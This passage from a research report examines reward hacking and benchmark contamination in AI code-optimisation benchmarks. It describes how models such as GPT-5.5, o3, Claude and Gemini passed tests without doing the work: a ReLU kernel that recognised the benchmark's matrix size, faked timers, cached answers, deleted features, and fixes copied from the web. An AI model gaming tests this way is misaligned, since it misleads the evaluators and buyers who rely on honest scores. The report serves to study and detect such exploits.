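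Zhang and colleagues changed two things about the benchmark. The first was the PyTorch baseline. Recent Nvidia processors have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices quickly. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which rounds the numbers slightly. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves this mode off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by calling Nvidia's matrix library with the mode on. Any PyTorch user can get the same gain with one line of code, so the new baseline turned TF32 on.

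The second change was to check every kernel on four kinds of input. The original inputs are mostly random numbers between 0 and 1, and the new tests also multiplied them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel had to give correct answers in all four cases. The timing still used the original inputs.

Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels had a geometric mean speed of 1.43 times PyTorch's. With both changes, this fell to 0.88, so they were slower than PyTorch on average. The other models did worse:

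| Model (tested May 2026) | Speed relative to PyTorch | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks where it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

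GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on more than half the tasks, so these averages don't show that the models were bad at writing kernels. It did better with BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. In that format, its kernels for sequences of operations ran 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. However, even the stricter baseline ran PyTorch without its optional compiler, and compiled PyTorch would have been harder to beat on many of the longer tasks.

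The averages also depend on how closely a kernel's answers have to match PyTorch's. When Zhang and colleagues made the permitted error ten times smaller, GPT-5.5's average speed on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although its kernels were no faster. The average covers only correctly solved tasks, and the tighter limit mainly removed tasks on which GPT-5.5 had been slow.

### The kernel that returned its input

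The largest speed-up in the study came from the ReLU task. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test uses a matrix with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. None is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input matrix had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the kernel returned it unchanged. For any other size, it computed ReLU. The output passed the harness's correctness check, and the harness recorded a speed 374 times PyTorch's. When Zhang and colleagues made the inputs negative, the kernel still returned them unchanged and failed the check.

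This combines two of Mashey's worst practices. The size check recognises the benchmark, much as the FORTRAN compiler did by looking for "DONGARRA", and the special case gives wrong answers that the benchmark doesn't detect. The program would also pass a test that varied only the matrix size, because the genuine kernel would run at any other size.

Under fast_1, this kernel would count the same as one barely faster than PyTorch. A geometric mean is more sensitive to it. Across 100 tasks, one measured speedup of 374x raises the mean by about 6% compared with a kernel that only matches PyTorch.

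### Separating the baseline from the hidden tests

Most of GPT-5.5's fall from 1.43 to 0.88 came from the new baseline. On sequences of operations, where matrix multiplication often takes most of the time, turning on TF32 in the baseline cut the model's score from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where they cut the score by 15%, from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it to 0.90. TF32 does not speed up simple operations like ReLU, which are also the easiest to write shortcuts for.

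On 21.2% of the 250 tasks, the baseline alone cut at least one model's speed-up by half or more. On another 11.6%, at least one model's kernel passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Both happened on 2.4%.

A model that used TF32 did nothing improper, and its high score came from comparison with a slow baseline. Not every kernel that failed the hidden tests was a hack, either. In one, GPT-5.5 made a mistake that human programmers also make. It calculated the spread of a set of numbers by subtracting two large, nearly equal quantities, which is a well-known source of rounding errors, and the kernel gave wrong answers when the inputs were three times as large.

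Three other tasks had to be removed because their correct answer is always zero. One of them takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. For all three tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote programs that just return zeros, and they ran 34, 71 and 235 times as fast as PyTorch. Including these tasks would have raised its score on sequences of operations from 0.85 to about 0.98. No hidden test could catch the programs, because zero is the right answer for every input, so the flaw was in the benchmark itself, as it was with the tiny benchmarks of the early 1980s.

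### Shortcuts that passed the hidden tests

Zhang and colleagues then looked for hacks among the 453 kernels that passed all four tests and still beat PyTorch. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, reviewed the code independently and agreed on six suspects. The researchers cleared two, which had only fixed the length of a loop to suit the size of the data, as human kernel programmers routinely do. They counted the other four as hacks.

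One of the four, also by GPT-5.5, is hard to classify. The task is to multiply a row of 32,768 numbers together one by one and record every intermediate product. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for a 32-bit number after about 150 steps, and the computer stores it as zero. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops multiplying at that point, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

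Zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel's answers are correct unless an infinity or an invalid value comes later in the row. The kernel therefore almost passes Weicker's test of correctness. It does less well on Mashey's test of usefulness elsewhere, because it saves time only on rows whose product shrinks to zero.

The count of four hacks in 453 kernels is probably too low. Only GPT-5.5 flagged another 34, and only Claude Sonnet flagged another eight. Zhang and colleagues thought most of the 34 were arguable edge cases, but they described the eight as incorrect algebra whose errors happened to be small enough to pass. The judges had also written some of the kernels they reviewed.

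For the four tasks with genuine hacks, the researchers removed the exact sizes and input ranges from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels used the same shortcut. Four tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that the models had been relying on those details.

Checking a few outputs can miss much cruder errors. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) tested faulty kernels on KernelBench's softmax task, including some they had made by adding bugs to working kernels. Softmax turns each row of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average fraction is about 0.0000025, while KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.0001. A kernel that left half of its outputs unwritten passed. By the same arithmetic, a kernel that returned only zeros would have been within that limit.

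They also found that a simple, correct kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector failed because it added the numbers in a different order from PyTorch and so rounded them differently. They propose requiring a mathematical proof that a kernel is correct. Language-model agents wrote kernels with such proofs for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. A proof would rule out the ReLU shortcut, but not a correct program that is fast only on the benchmark's inputs.

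### Fooling the clock, and the hardware limit

Many exploits target the harness and have little to do with the particular task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's own developers, lists four common ones:

1. The model writes no kernel and calls PyTorch or one of Nvidia's libraries instead.
2. It writes a kernel but never uses it, and calls ready-made code to get the answer.
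3. Its program does nothing at all. The harness looks for the answer in a piece of memory that still holds PyTorch's correct answer, and accepts it.
4. The program does the work where the timer cannot see it, for example in a separate queue of operations on the graphics processor.

The first two produce correct answers and may be sensible engineering, since Nvidia's libraries are very fast. They count as hacks only because KernelBench is supposed to test kernel writing, whereas the last two make the measurement false.

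The lab recommends comparing each result with the hardware's maximum speed. In its example, an Nvidia H100 processor multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers. Each of the 4,096² entries in the answer needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The H100 can do at most 990 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.139 milliseconds.

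The processor also has to read both matrices and write the answer. Moving those 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 million bytes, takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The processor can transfer data while it calculates, so the minimum time is the larger figure, 0.139 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to take less than that, it has not done the whole calculation, or the timer is wrong.

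The same check would have exposed GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel even without negative test inputs. Reading and writing that matrix moves about 12.9 billion bytes, which takes an H200 at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a genuine kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second. The lab reports that PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds for ReLU on an H100.

A hardware limit can expose only impossible speeds. If PyTorch takes ten times as long as the limit, a cheating program can appear nine times as fast as PyTorch without being flagged. The limit also assumes that the work is necessary. Lin and colleagues calculate their limits from the size of the data, so a program that correctly returned zeros for one of KernelBench's always-zero tasks would look suspicious too. They treat a running time below the limit as a reason to inspect the program and recheck the limit.

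The update to KernelBench also made many tasks larger. The original ReLU test took only 0.013 milliseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide differences between fast and slow kernels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had excluded 43 tasks when it used KernelBench, including some whose output barely changed with the input. The update repaired tasks where possible and replaced the few that couldn't be repaired.

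### One submission in seven

SOL-ExecBench provides the most detailed count of such exploits. Lin and colleagues at Nvidia had AI agents write fast programs for all the benchmark's tasks and submit them repeatedly to its harness. By the time they published in March 2026, the harness and a language-model reviewer had rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking.

The most common exploit, found in 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task specified and then convert the answer back. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions with ones that reported shorter times, and 2.5% put work in a queue that the timer did not measure. A further 1.6% saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

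The harness now gives each timed run a fresh copy of the inputs at a slightly different memory address, so a program can't use the address to look up a saved answer. It also checks whether anyone has replaced the timing functions. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer reading the source couldn't follow.

The largest category is also the most debatable, because Lin and colleagues, like MLPerf, allow less precise numbers within tight error limits, and a different limit would have produced a different count. The 14.5% is a share of everything the agents submitted while searching for faster programs, so it does not give the share of final results that were false.

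### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known false speed-up came from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that had not noticed the exploit. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for graphics processors. The company claimed that these kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. With its report, Sakana released the best kernels and a dataset of all the others, which the report described as "verified".

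Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups. Sakana AI then said in a statement that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which had let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Hackster, 2025) quotes the statement, and the copy in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) includes the company's thanks to a reader who had tested the kernels.

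Sakana AI said that combining language models with evolutionary search is powerful but "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". Evolutionary search produces many programs, keeps those with the best scores and uses them to produce more. If one program in a thousand fools the harness, even by accident, it will probably have one of the best scores, and the search will then make more programs like it.

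The company's researchers later developed a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. Their paper on it, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, points to "exploitable loopholes" in existing benchmarks. Releasing the kernels had embarrassed the company, but it also let outsiders find the mistake within days, when a score alone would have let them do little more than doubt the result.

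### GSO's HackDetector

Models that work on real software can take more shortcuts, because a large codebase has many features that a performance test never uses. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe HackDetector, a system they added to GSO in November 2025.

HackDetector uses GPT-5 to classify the model's patch as a hack or not, given the tests, the expert's patch and a short set of criteria. It repeats this several times independently and takes the majority answer. It measures confidence as the share of answers that match the majority, so four matching answers out of five give a confidence of 80%.

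On average, the system flagged about 30% of the models' attempts as hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed them. For OpenAI's o3, that figure was as high as 30%.

To score on GSO, a patch must pass the correctness tests and nearly match the expert's speed. Most hacks were too crude to meet this standard, and those that met it made up only 1 to 5% of attempts. But scores were low at the time, so even this small share could change the models' ranking. With hacks removed, o3 fell from second to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth. GSO's leaderboard now has a "Hack-Adjusted" column next to the ordinary score.

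A longer version of the post, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, describes four hacks:

- In a task on NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically when it starts. The file made the test load a different copy of NumPy, with o3's own fast function inserted. The test never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.
- GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with one that looked up the answer in a table. The table covered all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, the type that some of the tests used. Other numbers still went to the original function, which was no faster.
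- Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to check quickly whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. Its code looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it would return rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to a file. The tests did not try to save any.

GPT-5's table is the closest of the four to an ordinary optimisation. A table is a legitimate way to speed up a function with few possible inputs, and this one gave correct answers. But the expert improved the function itself, while GPT-5 put a substitute in front of it that lacked some of the function's other features. The objection to the table, as to the string copy in Dhrystone, is that it was too narrow.

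Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of suspected hacks by hand, but they don't report how often it raises false alarms or misses hacks. They also say that what counts as a hack can be "surprisingly ambiguous". Asking GPT-5 several times reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct those it makes every time. The 30% and 18% figures are therefore best read as estimates for 2025 models.

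Shetty and colleagues found that models often wrote fast paths for the particular inputs they had seen, and that many of these patches failed GSO's other tests. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up an image-processing library by adding the compiler flag -O3, although the library already used an optimised build.

### Rules written for kernels

Some newer benchmarks use rules as well as the test harness to prevent these exploits. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, requires the submitted kernel to do the work itself and run entirely on the processor under test. A program that hands the task to an existing library breaks the rules even if its answers are correct. The developers also keep some details of their checks secret so that nobody can write a program to avoid them.

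*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel inside the software that companies use to run language models, and measures how soon the first piece of text appears and how quickly the rest follows. A kernel that speeds up only an isolated test therefore gains nothing. The timer and the accuracy test run as separate processes that the kernel can't reach, which makes tampering much harder. But a very good kernel may make little difference to the speed of the whole system, so the score is a weaker measure of how well the model writes kernels.

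### What a model did and what its developer intended

GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU shortcut during the test, from a prompt that included the size and range of the inputs, so nobody at OpenAI needed to write it. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut "deliberate" reward hacking, because its size check matches the test exactly and the program contains a genuine kernel for every other size. That describes the program fairly, but it is not evidence that OpenAI wanted its model to behave this way.

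The GSO prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, tells models not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the test and to keep the software working as before. Models that wrote narrow fast paths or deleted features broke these explicit instructions.

Developers can cause this behaviour without intending it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's attempts that score well, so if a shortcut scores well, the training encourages shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to prevent this problem, known as reward hacking, by designing their training tasks carefully. Training a model on KernelBench itself, with measured speed as the reward, could teach it to exploit that benchmark's harness in particular.

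Some apparent exploits may not be attempts to cheat. In one SOL-ExecBench submission, the program recorded operations so that it could replay them quickly, which is a standard technique. The recording missed the main calculation because of a mismatch between two pieces of software. The first run gave the right answer and passed the check, but the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues class this as a sophisticated exploit, but a human programmer could have made the same mistake.

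A buyer who relies on the score is misled whatever the intent, and whoever publishes it is responsible for checking it, as Sakana AI found. But intent affects the fix. A better harness can stop a model from improvising a shortcut during the test. It does much less about a model that learned the tasks or their solutions in training, because that model can submit a correct and genuinely fast program with no trick for a reviewer to find.

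## How far are language models themselves tuned to published tasks?

Some developers openly train language models on benchmark tasks, and in November 2026 researchers showed that one model had memorised almost all of a well-known coding test. Very few people have checked how much such tuning has raised scores on code-optimisation benchmarks, so its effect is unclear.

A model can benefit from a published benchmark in four ways:

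- Its developer trains it on the benchmark's own tasks and says so.
- Its developer trains it on other tasks that resemble the benchmark's.
- The benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests get into its training data, by accident or on purpose.
- The model looks up the answer while it works on the task.

### Training on KernelBench itself

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels using 180 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's two easier levels. They started with QwQ-32B, a general-purpose model, and used reinforcement learning on the kernels it wrote. A kernel that gave wrong answers scored zero. A correct one scored:

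0.3 + (PyTorch's time ÷ the kernel's time)

A correct kernel twice as fast as PyTorch therefore scored 2.3. The model had four rounds to write a kernel, see how it performed and revise it. Each kernel's reward also included 40% of the next kernel's score, 16% of the score after that, and so on. A first kernel that failed would still earn 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89, if the next two scored 1.3 and 2.3. This stopped the training from discouraging a promising draft that merely failed to compile.

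KernelBench has no separate training and test sets. Baronio and colleagues therefore wrote 80 new tasks by the same method and tested the trained model, Kevin-32B, on these and the 20 tasks they had left out of training. Each model made 16 attempts at every task, with eight rounds per attempt:

| | QwQ-32B | Kevin-32B | OpenAI o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, best of 16 attempts | 56% | 82% | 38% |
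| Speed relative to PyTorch, best of 16 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Correct, average attempt | 11% | 46% | 22% |
| Speed relative to PyTorch, average attempt | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

A failed attempt counts as a speed of zero, which is why the averages are so low. Kevin beat PyTorch on average only when scored on the best of 16 attempts.

Kevin was never trained on the test tasks, so it can't have got these gains by memorising answers. But the test tasks resemble the training tasks and use the same harness, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this harness accepts. Many of the failed kernels in an earlier training run needed only a small syntax or compilation fix to work. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how well Kevin would speed up other kinds of code.

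Holding out tasks also works only if later testers know which tasks were held out. *ConCuR* (2025) compares Kevin with other models on all 200 tasks in the two easier levels, grouped by difficulty. In the hardest group, Kevin solved 67.3% of the tasks within ten attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think solved 49.0%. Kevin had trained on nine-tenths of the 200 tasks, so the comparison probably makes it look better than it is.

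### Training on similar tasks

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took their initial training tasks from outside KernelBench. They collected 8,000 requests for kernels from another project's dataset and had GPT-5 answer each one over five rounds of revision. They trained a smaller model on these examples, continued its training with reinforcement learning, and tested it on KernelBench.

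With extra rounds of revision, 31.6% of Dr. Kernel-14B's kernels for short sequences of operations ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This looks like a cleaner test than running Kevin on all of KernelBench. But KernelBench consists largely of standard operations such as matrix multiplication, so any large collection of kernel tasks is likely to include some of the same operations.

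Liu and colleagues also used KernelBench scores to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Suppose ten equally good versions would each solve 30% of such tasks in the long run. On a test of 100 tasks, their scores would vary by several points through luck alone, and the best of the ten would average about 37% if their results were independent. The real effect must be smaller because versions of the same model tend to solve the same tasks, but Dr. Kernel's lead over GPT-5 was only three points. SPEC similarly lets testers search for the best flags.

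Training can also tune a model to a scoring rule. In training, AutoTriton, another kernel-writing model, earned a reward only for correct answers that contained the marker identifying a kernel in the Triton language. The model sometimes included a marked kernel but never called it. Liu and colleagues found such hacks in about 10% of its answers to KernelBench's single-operation tasks. On sequences of operations, 30.6% of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

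Developers who train on tasks similar to a benchmark's often check that they haven't included the benchmark's own tasks. *Tmax* (2026), which describes training tasks for agents that use a computer's command line, reports a typical check. The check flags any training task that shares 13 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with a task description in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, and it flagged none. This rules out direct copying of the descriptions, but a reworded task would pass even if it had the same solution.

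### Test problems in the training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. (This use of "base" is unrelated to SPEC's base results.) Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, often with reinforcement learning.

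*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to detect whether benchmark problems leaked into a base model's training data. The researchers gave each model a few solved problems and one unsolved problem from a benchmark. Evaluation software normally stops a model once it has answered, but the researchers let the model keep writing and checked whether it produced other problems from the same benchmark. If it did, it had almost certainly seen them in training, because they were not in the input.

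One of the benchmarks was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021. After answering one problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, each with its reference solution. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

The researchers counted a HumanEval problem as leaked only if the model reproduced the entire description and the entire reference solution, apart from differences in capitalisation and spacing. A solution with different variable names did not count, even if it worked.

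They also calculated an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked problem as wrong but leaves the total number of problems unchanged. These are the results for HumanEval:

| Base model | Problems leaked | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% |

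ERNIE leaked 158 of the 164 problems and solved the other six, so its Anti-Hack score was 6 ÷ 164, or 3.7%, the highest possible with that many leaks. The score counts every leaked problem as one the model would have failed without having seen it, which is surely too harsh for problems this easy. MiMo solved about 98% of the problems it did not leak. It may be good at simple Python, or it may have memorised those problems too.

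The researchers ran the same test on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE had the highest average ordinary score of the four models, at 85.2%, and the lowest Anti-Hack average, at 68.6%. DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. More than a third of that loss came from WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that has just seen one sentence of a pair can often write the other without having seen it before, and the researchers warn against treating these matches as leaks.

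The test can't show whether anyone deliberately put HumanEval into the training data. ERNIE reproduced the problems in order, so its training data probably included a copy of the whole benchmark, not just scattered discussions of single problems.

Leading labs also treat leaked tests as a problem. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, because it was concerned about contamination. Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged tasks from the results it reported for Claude Opus 4.7.

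### How much leaked tests raise scores

Leaked material affects some benchmarks much more than others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, compares two matched training runs, one with benchmark material in the data and one without. Removing the material lowered scores considerably on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way.

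*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more extreme experiment. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. On average, it scored 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks than a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. Even with three copies of the questions from a 2024 mathematics competition in its training data, its score on them rose only from 29% to 40%.

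A much larger model might remember more, but a leaked answer doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. Leaks may also affect HumanEval differently from a benchmark where each answer is a long patch to a large codebase.

### Hidden rules that a model already knew

There are also signs that tests leaked into the post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot said it had used much more reinforcement learning than before, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

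In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent receives instructions for a task, and hidden tests check its work. On 3 November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. They found that Kimi K3 never did this. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

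*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then repeated the test with one attempt per task. When solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro produced apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 (14.3%) and K3 on one (1.6%). The paper also tried writing the opening of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. This produced such rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for K3.1 Pro and six (9.1%) for K3.

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't say how high or low each voice may go, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could guess the ranges from the standard ones in music textbooks.

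A more striking case is a task on measuring radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason for making it, but left it out because it wrongly interpreted its instructions as forbidding it. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule and may have made mistakes. A model asked to list its instructions may also invent plausible ones. But the same judge assessed K3, so general errors of this kind are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 34 tasks against six.

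If a lab used the benchmark's tasks for reinforcement learning, attempts that broke a hidden rule would score badly, so the model could learn the rule from its scores without seeing the text of the hidden test. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 mostly adjusted, repaired or removed existing tasks, so training on an earlier version could have been enough. Moonshot does not seem to have replied publicly, and outsiders can't tell from these results which tasks it used.

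### Looking up the answer

A model that learned nothing about a benchmark in training may still find the answer during the test. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from the history of public software projects, so the correct patch is often on the internet and sometimes in the files the agent receives.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a 2026 study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Another AI agent audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a bug-fixing benchmark. It concluded that in 57% of the runs, Opus had found the developers' fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, Opus had found the fix in the project's saved history. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

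In one task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The copy of jq on the test machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then built a stricter harness that hid the project's history and blocked the internet, except for sites the agent needed to install software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

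These drops are much smaller than the share of answers that Opus looked up. Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. Opus could therefore probably have solved around three-quarters of the tasks it looked up. When an audit finds a copied answer, the run was a poor test of skill, but the model may still have been able to solve the task.

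The stricter harness also changed the ranking of models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by about three points with the standard harness and trailed it by more than four with the strict one. The software vendor Superconductor likewise found that its leaderboard changed after it blocked access to later versions of the code.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and has an interest in how people see its models, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study more credible. Jain notes that the size of the drops depends on the prompt, and that agents tried more hacks when told to work without stopping. Blocking the internet may also have kept agents from documentation that a programmer would normally read.

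All these tasks involve fixing bugs, but an agent could look up a faster version of a function in the same way. GSO's expert patches come from public codebases, so its scores also depend on what the agent can access during the test.

### The evidence on optimisation benchmarks

There is very little direct evidence about leaked answers in optimisation benchmarks. The clearest test is in *FormulaCode* (2026), which asks agents to speed up large codebases. *FormulaCode* compared the agents' patches with the experts' character by character and found that they shared at most about 6% of their content. If agents had been copying, the patches that came close to the expert's performance should have looked more like the expert's code, but they did not.

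This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but it doesn't rule out recall of the expert's idea. An optimisation can often be described in a sentence, such as "store this result instead of calculating it every time", and a model that recalled the idea could write its own code for it. *PatchBench* (2026) gives an example from security fixes, in which the agent added the same check as the human developer, in the same place and with the same result, but used a different error message and an extra comment. The two patches would look quite different in an ordinary text comparison.

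Researchers have made arguments about contamination in GSO, but apparently no one has run such a test on it. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues argued that contamination was not yet a risk because every model passed less than 5% of the tasks. Scores have since risen above 40%, so this argument no longer holds. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, looked at ten public sets of results for GSO and a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency. On 384 of the 450 tasks they could use, at least one agent matched or beat the expert's patch.

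Shetty and colleagues also argued that a model whose patch is much faster than the expert's must be doing more than reproducing memorised code. This is a better argument, since an exact copy of the expert's patch would only match its speed. But a model could improve on the expert's idea, or reproduce a faster version that the developers wrote later.

In one experiment, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini descriptions of the expert's strategy for each task, including which files to change. It still passed only 5.7% of the tasks on the first attempt. In 2025, then, models had trouble carrying out an optimisation even when they knew what to do. Newer models are much better programmers, so the same descriptions might now help much more.

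Leaked answers might not noticeably raise scores on SWE-Perf, a third benchmark of this kind. Chen and colleagues ran its expert patches on four types of machine and found a median change in running time of only 0.03%, so a model that had memorised the patches would often gain almost nothing measurable.

### Why finding no leaked text does not clear a model

A search for leaked text can miss many test problems that the model has already seen. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but adds more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. In the continuation test, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but only 6.1% of the problems counted as leaked under the strict rule, which also required the solution to match. Although ERNIE had clearly seen the questions, its Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ was still 78.7%, compared with an ordinary score of 84.8%.

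The result also depends on the prompt and on how much text the model is allowed to write. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no matches does not prove the training data were clean. The continuation test needs a base model, so outsiders cannot run it when a lab offers only a finished assistant.

Testing the base model may not be enough either. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models that had seen a set of school mathematics problems in pre-training with models that had not. The base models scored about the same, but a gap could appear after post-training.

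A model trained on a benchmark with reinforcement learning may never have seen a leaked answer. Kevin's developers trained it on 180 KernelBench tasks, but the benchmark contains no expert kernels, and Kevin learned from kernels it had written itself. A search for memorised reference solutions would find nothing, and we know about the training because the developers disclosed it.

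## What would base and peak mean for a language model?

For a language model, a base result could mean that a lab used the same released model and the same ordinary settings on every task. For a peak result, the lab could choose prompts, tools and effort separately for each benchmark. The difference between the two scores would show the gain from tuning those settings, but not the gain from training the model on the benchmark's tasks, because that training raises both scores.

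Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply SPEC's base and peak rules to language models. The closest work is *Emerging trends*, a 2024 paper by Church and Alonso that draws on Mashey's talk "Lessons from SPEC". They compare a general-purpose model to a processor, and prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) to programming it. They want to borrow SPEC's idea of a single credible score that buyers can use to see how much better one product is than another. SPEC also has a machine-learning committee, but in *The State of AI/ML Benchmarking* its chair, Kang, describes a plan to measure computational efficiency and says it is premature to discuss specifics. The mapping and rules below are therefore this report's own analysis, and no benchmark uses them.

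### Matching the parts

In code optimisation, a model resembles a compiler more than a processor, because it takes working code and produces a faster version. Most other parts of a SPEC test then have a natural counterpart:

| SPEC CPU | Code-optimisation benchmark |
|---|---|
| Compiler | The released model |
| Flags | Prompt, scaffold, reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before answering), number of attempts |
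| Assertion flags | Promises in the prompt that the code does not guarantee, such as "no input is negative" |
| Feedback-directed optimisation | Timing a program on the task and revising it |
| Training input | Tests that the model can run while it works |
| Reference input | Hidden tests that decide the score |
| General availability | The version that customers can use |

Hidden inputs only need to be hidden from the model during the task. SPEC's reference inputs are not secret either, since every tester has a copy. KernelBench does not meet this condition, because the model sees the code that generates the inputs used for scoring.

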